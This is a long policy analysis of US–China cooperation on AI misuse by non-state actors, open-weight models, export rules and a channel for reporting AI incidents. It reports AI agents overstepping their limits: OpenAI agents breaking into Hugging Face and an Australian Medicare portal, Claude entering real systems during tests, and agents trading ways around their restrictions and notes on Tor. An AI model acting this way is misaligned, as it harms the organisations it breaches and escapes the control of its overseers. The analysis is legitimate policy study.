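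Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, cites the use of AI by non-state actors as one reason that arms control is an imperfect guide to AI. Arms-control talks have mostly been about states threatening each other, while a terrorist group with a capable model could threaten both countries at once.

### The promised protocol

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised in a CNBC interview during the Beijing summit that the US and Chinese delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful AI models (Lawder, Reuters, 14 May). Officials had been warning that criminals or terrorists might use the AI model Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system.

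MacCarthy and Schonander quote Bessent as saying that non-state actors should not "get a hold of these models". Keeping people from getting a model is much harder than keeping them from misusing it, and it is hopeless for an open-weight model.

The United States intends to establish a protocol, but Beijing has not confirmed this and neither government has published one. The AI passages of both September texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, do not mention a protocol. By then, according to Yeni Safak, Bessent was describing the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as something future talks could address.

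Bessent told CNBC that he didn't think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and "roll those out to the world". These remarks also gave Beijing a reason to be wary of the protocol, since a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a set of American rules that Chinese companies would have to follow.

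### Criminals, contractors, companies and other countries

Non-state actors and third parties have very different ties to governments, and a government can do more about some of them than others.

| Who misuses the model | What a government can usually do | When it would be at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and terrorists | Investigate, arrest, shut down servers and accounts | It knew about them and did nothing |
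| Contractors and proxies working for a state | Choose their targets, pay them, supply their tools | It ordered, directed or equipped the attack |
| Private companies | Require safety tests, checks on users and reports of misuse | It required nothing, or ignored violations |
| Third countries that receive models or computing power | Attach conditions and stop further supply | It kept supplying them after learning of the misuse |

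Under international law, a state is responsible for what private hackers do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. This test is hard to meet. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for the abuses the rebels committed.

Some American analysts doubt that private Chinese companies belong in a separate category from the state. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) cites China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services, and concludes that any Chinese company can serve as an instrument of the state. The law does give Beijing that power, but it isn't evidence that Beijing used the power in a particular case. If Washington treated every act by a Chinese company as an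 act of the state, Beijing would have no reason to police its companies.

### What the duty might require

The nearest existing rule, from the same 2015 United Nations report as the norm on critical infrastructure, is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A group of UN experts explained in 2021 that a government should take reasonable steps once it learns of such an act, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks.

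Under a 2015 UN norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information and communications technology. The norm is hard to apply to AI because it covers territory, but a gang in one country can run a Chinese model on a server in another. "Internationally wrongful act" is also a legal term for a breach by a state, so a lawyer could argue that the norm doesn't cover an ordinary ransomware attack. A US–China version could avoid both problems by naming the harm, such as disabling a hospital, and by covering a country's online services as well as its territory.

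The word "knowingly" would still protect a government that avoided finding out. A duty to act when told would make that harder. A loose precedent dates from 2021, when Biden told Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that he expected Moscow to act against ransomware gangs on its soil if Washington supplied enough information, even if the Russian state had not sponsored them. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the REvil gang, saying it had acted at American request. The cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. So a rival government can act on a tip when it wants to, but may stop when relations worsen.

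A government should also be held responsible for how it responds to a warning, not for every attack it fails to prevent. If Washington punished Beijing whenever an attack came from a Chinese server, Chinese police would have less reason to chase gangs, because they could never catch them all and Beijing would still be punished for the attacks they missed. In the earlier example, the chance of catching a real breach had to exceed 35% when the risk of undeserved punishment was 10%. If that risk were 30%, the chance would have to exceed 55%.

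Companies would have to screen users. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check who is asking to use its most dangerous abilities, but resellers weaken these checks, as Anthropic discovered with its Chinese users.

The last part of the duty, not arming proxies, depends least on how others behave. A government would promise not to give a militia or a criminal group a model stripped of its safeguards, or the computing power to run one. The promise should cover the supply itself, because the Nicaragua case suggests that it is easier to prove that a government equipped a group than that it directed a particular attack.

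### The Brookings–Tsinghua essays

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had worked on this subject before Bessent raised it. In January 2026 they published four essays, two by Americans and two by Chinese scholars, on whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state actors. Chan made three proposals in the lead essay of *AI risks from non-state actors*.

- The two countries would agree on guidelines for what models may help with in cyber, chemical and biological matters. Otherwise malicious users will pick whichever country's models have the weakest limits, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
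- They would share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their requests.
- They would set up emergency channels, partly because a group might disguise an attack on one country to look as if it came from the other.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese authors, agrees with most of this on the condition that cooperation deals with specific dangers such as intrusions into hospital or financial networks, proceeds in small steps, and does not hold back the development of poorer countries. Qi also thinks the danger comes from AI tools in combination with the conditions around them. A biological design tool is more dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised and materials cross borders easily, so tightening laboratory rules may do as much good as restricting the tool.

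Zheng Lefeng, the other Chinese author, doubts that two countries are enough. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists relied on making each government responsible for the companies and people under its jurisdiction, on a shared view that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable, and on controlling scarce materials such as uranium, which have no equivalent in AI. Zheng would therefore start with red lines between Washington and Beijing, then take them to the United Nations and clarify there what each state must do to prevent misuse. The Security Council imposed a duty of this kind in 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

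Michael O'Hanlon, the second American author, supports Chan's proposals but suspects they will fail unless the major powers stop preparing to use the same technologies against each other. He ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a way to live together, which would be difficult to achieve through an AI dialogue.

Chan's information-sharing proposal looks the most useful of the three, and the riskiest. Each company sees only part of what a criminal group does, and a group that Anthropic bans may switch to DeepSeek the next day. But shared records would also let a rival country's security services see who has been asking what. The guidelines would work only for models that run on a company's own servers.

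### Models that nobody can recall

The main argument against releasing the weights of dangerous models is that "open-weight models cannot be recalled once released", as the 2026 International AI Safety Report puts it, quoted by China Daily. People can also run them without any company monitoring their use.

In October, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

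GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in August, was the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when American government testers examined it. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes an evaluation by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Anthropic found a smaller gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos on a narrower skill. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, and Mythos did so in 14%.

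The American testers estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems. If that gap persists, restricting an American model gives defenders roughly four months before anyone can download something comparable. That is enough time to fix many flaws, but probably not those in every hospital's old equipment.

One objection to this argument is that the United States can hardly ask China to ban open models when it does not restrict them itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 praised such models for their "geostrategic value".

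Defenders use open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a Z.ai open model helped contain them, according to Xiao. Wei (2026) concludes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer. The incident shows that a company can lose control of a model whose weights it keeps secret, but it is weaker evidence about the risk from criminals, who could download the same Z.ai model the defenders used. How much each side gains probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what the model finds.

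Limits on open models would also fall mostly on Chinese companies, which have won users around the world by giving their models away. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat any pressure over open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. They recommend keeping open-source policy out of the talks and having the two countries work together on making open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem. In practice, open-source policy and safety are hard to separate, because one obvious way to make a dangerous open model safer is to delay its release.

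### Testing, delay and partial release

Chinese companies have begun to try measures short of keeping every model closed. According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent removed some cyber abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before the release.

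Z.ai's warnings are worth copying, since they gave some defenders a head start. But the model it then released refused no requests in Irregular's tests, so testing achieves little unless the company has decided in advance which results would stop a release. Leaving hacking material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, considers leaving it out a good balance between cost and effect but "not perfect".

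A US–China pledge could cover models above an agreed level of ability. Before publishing such a model's weights, a company would test a version without safeguards and give defenders early access for a fixed period. It would withhold the weights if the model still crossed the danger threshold. Companies in both countries could go on releasing most of their models.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It warned that tools that can write and alter malicious code could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if non-state actors acquired them, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry said in a statement carried by Xinhua that the draft would ban exports of these tools and require licences for AI that helps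 find software flaws.

The draft rules for large models are looser than they first appear. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a model's core technology under control: training that took at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. By late October, no released Chinese model had reached the calculation threshold, and only four had reached the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3, the open model that most worried American testers, had reached neither. Only the top-ten threshold could apply to a model like it, and the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

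Under China's planned AI export curbs, open-source releases would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Companies could also keep selling online access to restricted models abroad without an export licence, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A foreign gang could therefore still download most models or pay for online access to them. For now, the rules mainly give Beijing information, because exporters had to start registering the listed technologies immediately.

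Third countries would get uneven treatment, since the ministry promised easier terms for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July. If a member's security service passed a Chinese model to a militia, Beijing would face questions about whether it had set conditions on passing the model on and whether it would cut off supply when someone broke them. Washington would face the same questions if an ally did this.

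### Does Beijing share the worry?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire accepts that a terrorist's biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries. But he argues that Beijing's priorities come mainly from its fear of falling further behind the United States, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He cites the Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls, and China's long reluctance to accept arms control. He wants the United States to tighten export controls first, hoping that China would negotiate seriously if it were far behind.

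Chinese experts describe the danger much as Americans do. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun lists AI's power to "enable" terrorist organisations among the risks neither country can handle alone. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opening for early cooperation, and points out that the chair's statement at Shanghai's AI conference in July included a call for joint work against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal networks.

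Essays and conference statements are easy to produce, so what Beijing and its companies have done since is better evidence. McGuire was writing before the May summit. The October draft and the weaker hacking abilities of November's models both put Chinese companies at some disadvantage, which is hard to explain if Beijing has no concern about misuse. Yet Charles Li of TeamT5, a firm that tracks hacking in Asia, thinks Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets to keep at home. The automatic licences for open releases also suggest that Beijing still puts growth first. McGuire may be right about the order of Beijing's priorities even if its fear of criminals is sincere.

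A larger difficulty is that the two governments may disagree about which non-state actors are threats. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, put threats to "political security" first in his list of six AI risks. Chen wrote of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives" who use AI to spread political rumours. American law protects many of those people. Xiao's suggestion that the two governments coordinate against AI-generated disinformation could run into the same problem.

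If the red line covered all "malicious non-state actors", Beijing could ask an American company for the records of a Chinese dissident who had used its chatbot to write leaflets. A red line that named specific acts, such as disrupting a hospital or seeking help with a biological weapon, would give Washington firm grounds to refuse such requests, but it would also exclude some of what Beijing wants from the arrangement.

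### A gang in a third country

Suppose a gang in a country allied with neither government downloads a Chinese open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The gang then uses servers rented in Singapore to lock an American hospital group's records, and demands a ransom.

Suppose a criminal gang outside China uses a Chinese open model, running on servers in Singapore, to attack a target in the United States. The gang's own government can arrest its members and Singapore can shut down the servers, but Beijing can do neither, and it cannot recall the model. If the developer skipped a pre-release test that Beijing had agreed to require, Beijing would have broken its commitment, even though nobody in China took part in the attack. If the developer ran the test properly and the model stayed below the agreed threshold, China would not be responsible for the gang's use of it. Washington would have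 to accept the same rule if a gang used an American open model against a hospital in Wuhan.

Once Washington told it about the attack, Beijing could still have the developer explain to the hospital's defenders how the model tends to behave, and could close any accounts the gang held with Chinese companies. If Beijing received clear evidence about those accounts and left them open, it would breach the duty to act when told.

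The government of the country where a gang is based may refuse to help because it has made no promise to anyone. China and the United States have influence over different countries, so a joint request could get a response from governments that would ignore an American one. This is the practical case for Zheng's view that a bilateral red line has to expand to include other countries.

### A contractor with two clients

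A Chinese hacking company reads foreign officials' email for a state security bureau. It also steals research data for a private client, using the same servers and AI agent. During the private job, the agent crashes the laboratory system of an American hospital.

In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon, alleging that it hacked some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the agencies what it found. China also has plenty of people to staff such firms. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* that the country has spent a decade building a system for training hackers and now has an industry producing capable open-weight models as well.

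Blame is much less certain when state and non-state attackers share tools. In the earlier attribution example, a link to a server used by the Chinese military raised the probability of a state order to 83%, assuming a 5% chance of finding such a link after a non-state attack. If contractors reused state servers for private work and that chance were 30%, the probabilities of a state order and a non-state attack would each be about 49%, with a malfunctioning agent making up the rest. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) argues more broadly that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

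The hospital outage was not an act of the Chinese state under the usual legal test, because no official ordered or directed it. But the security bureau chose this company, paid it and may have supplied the agent. A useful rule would hold a government responsible for any harm its contractors do with tools or access it gave them, whoever the client was. If a contractor used only its own tools, the government would have to stop the work and investigate once it was told.

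That rule would give the bureau a reason to make its contractors keep state and private work on separate systems and save the agent's logs. The United States also hires private companies for cyber work, but American law already forbids them to hack for private clients, so Washington would give up less. Beijing would have to acknowledge, at least privately, that it uses such contractors, before it could accept responsibility for what they do with its tools.

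## Warning the other side about an AI incident

Several of the hard cases so far involve an AI agent that causes harm no official ordered. A government that finds such an agent inside a power company will want to know at once whether it is under attack. A company in the other country may have the best answer. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up could carry the question and the reply.

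An AI incident is an event that may or may not violate a red line, which is a limit on conduct. An AI agent that enters a foreign network by mistake causes an incident even if nobody has crossed a red line. An accidental hospital outage is both an incident and a violation if the agreement covers accidents. Distinguishing incidents from violations helps because officials will hesitate to report an accident if the other side treats the report as an admission of a violation.

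### What the agreement leaves open

In September, each government described the channel in about a sentence. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had in mind warnings about each government's own models, which don't cover the case where a government finds an AI agent in its network and doesn't know whose it is.

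Neither government has said publicly what makes an incident serious, who will staff the channel, how soon a warning must come or whether the other side has to reply. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

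*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a hotline before the agreement, a few weeks after the Geneva talks. Two years later, incidents involving AI agents run by American companies were real cases on which to test the idea.

### What happened at Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

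Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. OpenAI didn't know either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI found out. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same event.

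The second case took much longer to surface. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

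OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the intrusion and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Accuracy is a fair reason for some delay, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. The Australian government was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed the intrusion and that the prime minister,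 Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate why.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

None of these accidents did much damage, and all the delays occurred between companies and governments on friendly terms. A Chinese victim would have less reason to believe the eventual explanation.

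### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company tests a new agent by asking it how much electricity data centres use in one Chinese province. The public figures are incomplete. The agent finds a flaw in a grid operator's reporting server and reads internal files. From there it reaches a computer that can send commands to substations, but it doesn't send any.

The grid operator might notice the intrusion, as Hugging Face did, or nobody might notice for weeks, as in Australia. Even if the operator's staff catch the intruder, they may not be able to trace it to the United States. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on an abandoned German wiki in the spring. The agents exchanged ways around their restrictions and notes on using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes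 from.

Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. No equivalent US federal rule requires the American company to report what its agent did. Beijing would therefore probably learn of the incident before Washington, and possibly before the only people who could explain it had investigated.

Once the company tells someone in Washington, an official has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report and find the right person in Beijing. Nobody has published a procedure for either step. If the company instead emails the grid operator, the email could go unread, and Chinese security officials might wonder why a foreign firm knew about the intrusion before they did.

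OpenAI's email to Services Australia is a reasonable template for what a warning should say, though not for when to send it. The email explained how the agent had got in and what it had read. The agent had also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no sign of deleted data or continuing access, and offered evidence and a briefing. A warning to Beijing would also need the times of the intrusion, the IP addresses the agent used, and confirmation that the company had shut the agent down. It would not have to reveal how the model works.

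To check the warning, Beijing could have engineers at the grid operator compare the times and addresses with their own records, look for files the agent had left behind, and see whether the activity had stopped. The engineers could also confirm that the flaw existed and repair it.

If the United States warned China that an American company's AI agent had got into a power grid by accident, Chinese officials could not check that it was an accident. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks* cites a TechCrunch report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos for offensive use, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working at the agency. A Chinese official who had read that might doubt the explanation, whichever American company the agent belonged to.

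### Why the order of events matters

If the United States warns China about an intrusion before China discovers it, the intrusion is more likely to have been an accident. Suppose that 200 intrusions into Chinese networks come from the United States, half of them deliberate and half accidental. Washington reports 60 of the accidents before Beijing discovers them, but only five of the deliberate operations, because a warning would ruin them. Deliberate operations then make up about 8% of the 65 intrusions that Washington reports first, compared with half of all 200.

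That leaves 40 accidents and 95 deliberate operations. Suppose Beijing discovers all of these intrusions itself and demands an explanation, and Washington says "accident" for 38 of the 40 accidents and 76 of the 95 operations. Of the 114 intrusions Washington calls accidents, 76, or about 67%, are deliberate. Calling an intrusion an accident is therefore reassuring if Washington does so before Beijing discovers it, but suspicious if it does so afterwards.

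Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents makes it riskier to stay silent. Once Beijing expects Washington to report accidents, an unreported intrusion looks more like an attack, even if the delay is due to a company taking four weeks to check its facts.

A government could also abuse the channel by claiming that a failed attack was an accident. It would gain little by doing so before the victim discovered the attack, because the victim could then fix the flaw. After discovering the attack, the victim should give the claim little weight unless it comes with records that the victim can check against its own.

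### Deadlines and the minutes of a crisis

The delays in the 2026 cases can be set beside the legal deadlines and the notice that an existing US–China military phone link requires.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face servers | Under 13 hours |
| From the start of the main Hugging Face attack to OpenAI recognising its own agents | 12 days |
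| From the Medicare breach to OpenAI recording it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to staff noticing it | About a day and a half |
| New York's reporting deadline, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| California's reporting deadline | 15 days |
| Notice needed to arrange a call on the Defense Telephone Link | 48 hours |

If the deadlines had run from 12 August, a New York report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 15 August and a California report by 27 August, both before OpenAI gave notice. But California's law mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have applied to reading some files on a statistics portal. Its reports also go to state officials, who do not handle diplomacy with China.

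Most of the Medicare delay came before OpenAI found the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten that part of the delay, but closer monitoring might. Fortune reports that OpenAI now pays more attention to the reasoning its agents write out as they work and the tools they use.

Even 72 hours would be far too long in a military crisis. If the agent switched off a substation while Chinese and American ships faced each other near Taiwan, Chinese commanders might have only minutes to judge whether the blackout was the first move in an attack. An American company that didn't know what its agent had done could not warn them in that time.

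If Beijing asked about a suspected AI incident, Washington might be able to answer sooner than it could find the incident unprompted and send a warning. OpenAI had to search billions of runs for any sign of misbehaviour, whereas a company asked about one internet address at one time could search for just that. American companies would need searchable records of what their agents contact, and staff available to answer at night. A reply might still take an hour, which would be too slow for a missile crew but might be soon enough for leaders deciding whether to retaliate.

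### What companies do not report

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary written in October, Lee and Hedlin argue that both governments would be relying on companies for information they do not yet have to supply. They point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two federal bills had stalled when they wrote. The companies that joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to find and fix safety problems, but the accord does not require them to tell a regulator, let alone set a deadline for doing so.

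A White House task force is working on ways for the government to receive reports of AI-related breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding. The federal centre that tests AI models is also short of money, with a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

Lee and Hedlin think the Chinese government has plenty of authority over AI developers, but that the wrong bodies hold it. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning agency all supervise AI, while many of the people who best understand the models work in research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. An official in Beijing might therefore have the power to order a Chinese developer to explain an incident, but be unable to tell whether the explanation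 was true.

Lee and Hedlin propose that Washington make testing mandatory and set rules for independent auditors, and that Beijing bring its regulators and technical experts together. They are right that governments cannot share information over a phone line if nobody has collected it. Their full programme could take years, though, and a narrower duty would cover the grid case. Each government could require its AI companies to report any unauthorised entry by their agents into a foreign government's systems or critical infrastructure within hours of discovering it.

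### The IAPS proposals

The most detailed public designs for a warning channel come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, agree that reporting inside both countries is weak but would start building the channel anyway, because building it will also take time. Their provisional plan, published after the May summit, is a voluntary exchange of technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors.

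The State Department could run the American side of the channel with help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which already deals with the leading developers. The State Department also hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges notices about nuclear weapons. China's foreign ministry could run the Chinese side, with technical help from the Cyberspace Administration. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. They also want both sides to use the channel routinely, so that the people at each end know each other before an emergency.

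Their definition of an incident requires an AI system to endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". The Medicare breach would not qualify. The agent in the Chinese grid would qualify only once it switched something off, when a warning would come too late to prevent a misreading. A lower threshold would work better for sensitive targets, so that any unauthorised entry into a power grid or a nuclear command system counted as an incident. The companies have disclosed few enough intrusions so far that this rule would produce a manageable number of notices, although that number could grow quickly as people run more agents.

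Elmgren and Koh would also keep disputes about blame out of the channel and handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere, which should help officials speak frankly. But in the first hours after an intrusion, nobody knows whether it was a hostile act by a state, and asking "is this yours?" already raises the question of blame. Officials could use the channel for factual questions about whose AI agent it was and leave accusations to diplomats.

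In the institute's second, broader proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, on both the civilian and military sides. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a drone straying off course.

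The reviews afterwards may be the most useful part, because a hotline alone would give the two sides no occasion to examine what went wrong. In the grid case, they could meet a month later to compare records, ask why the warning was late and change the procedure.

### Lessons from ships and telephones

Godek and Elmgren take their model from naval diplomacy, where rivals have long had to deal with dangerous encounters that neither government wanted. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some ships collided. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the two countries banned simulated attacks on each other's ships, agreed on signals and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Encounters became less dangerous overall, but the harassment did not end, and in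 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 gave the American and Chinese militaries a similar forum with fewer rules, and its record is weaker. The two sides did not agree on detailed rules for encounters until 2014, and the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. China also cancelled the forum's meetings in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

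One reason for the difference is that the American and Soviet navies shadowed each other around the world, so both wanted safer encounters. Most American–Chinese encounters happen near China, and Chinese officials have complained that safety rules make it easier for American forces to keep coming. AI accidents are more like the Soviet case because companies in both countries run AI agents on the open internet, and neither government wants foreign ones in its power grid.

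The military contacts have recently resumed. Officers from both countries held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Beijing announced a crisis communication memorandum in September, but progress on it has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves.

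### Whether China would pick up

The obvious objection is that Beijing often does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link. The People's Liberation Army declined the call, and China's defence ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel thinks the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident.

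One reply is that Austin was calling about a dispute, while the sender of an AI warning would be offering help. A Chinese grid operator with an intruder in its network has good reason to want the intruder's address. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for sustained communication, which suggests some Chinese experts see the benefit.

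The events of 1999 weaken this reply. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, President Bill Clinton tried to telephone his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, to apologise for what Washington said was a mistake. Jiang did not take the call for days. So Beijing has refused even an explanation of an accident. But many people in China believed the bombing was deliberate, and a friendly conversation would have looked weak. Chinese leaders would face much less pressure over an intrusion that had killed nobody and was not yet public.

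Elmgren and Koh also suggest bypassing the leaders. A duty officer at the Cyberspace Administration can accept a technical notice without seeming to forgive anyone. Routine use of the channel would help, because refusing a notice would then disrupt an established practice, whereas ignoring a rarely used phone line disrupts nothing. Even with both measures, China could suspend the channel, as it did with working-level talks on several unrelated subjects in 2022.

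The best protection is to design warnings that work without a conversation. A written message gives the grid operator the address to block and the flaw to repair, whether or not anyone in Beijing replies. The two governments could agree that the recipient will acknowledge each message within an hour, without comment, so that the sender knows it has arrived. The Chinese side would need someone on duty to pass the warning to the grid operator immediately, because it would be no use in a crisis if it sat in a mailbox until the next daily check.

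## Why the two governments find it hard to agree

The United States and China could fail to reach an agreement even if their officials settled what counts as an attack on a hospital and who would answer the phone after one. The two governments disagree about what AI talks are for, each suspects the other of using safety to get ahead, and they are also in a dispute over chips.

### Four ideas of what the talks are for

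Triolo does not expect arms control, but he thinks the two governments should define their red lines in advance. One argument for this is that definitions are hard to write during an emergency. If an AI agent shuts down a port, for example, officials need to know already whether that crosses a red line.

MacCarthy and Schonander think two governments that trust each other so little should start by comparing testing methods and safeguards. They would keep chips and access to American models off the agenda, and they would not have the talks aim for a treaty or even shared norms.

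*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks in its own interest, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. Some safety methods also make a model more capable, so each side would have to choose what to share. Sheehan suggests that a method making a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

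Parallel action works best where a government would act alone anyway. It works less well where each side would hold back only if the other did too. For example, either side may be unwilling to delay a dangerous model while a rival is selling its own. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

McGuire wants Washington to discuss safety with Beijing while tightening export controls, until China is far enough behind to accept real limits in return for modest ones on American models. He rejects the idea of letting China catch up and hoping it behaves well, or of waiting for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. But his main historical example supports the idea that a frightening event can lead governments to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in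 1963, within nine months of the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire says their earlier nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance.

Chinese experts have conditions of their own. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University's centre for AI governance, set out three in May, according to aisafetychina:

- *Reciprocity.* China would exchange incident reports and testing methods but would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone had designed.
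- *Limited scope.* The talks would cover dangers such as cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Neither side would use security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.
- *Openness.* Developing countries would have a say, so that AI governance did not become a club of a few powers.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly said in September that the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Safak reported.

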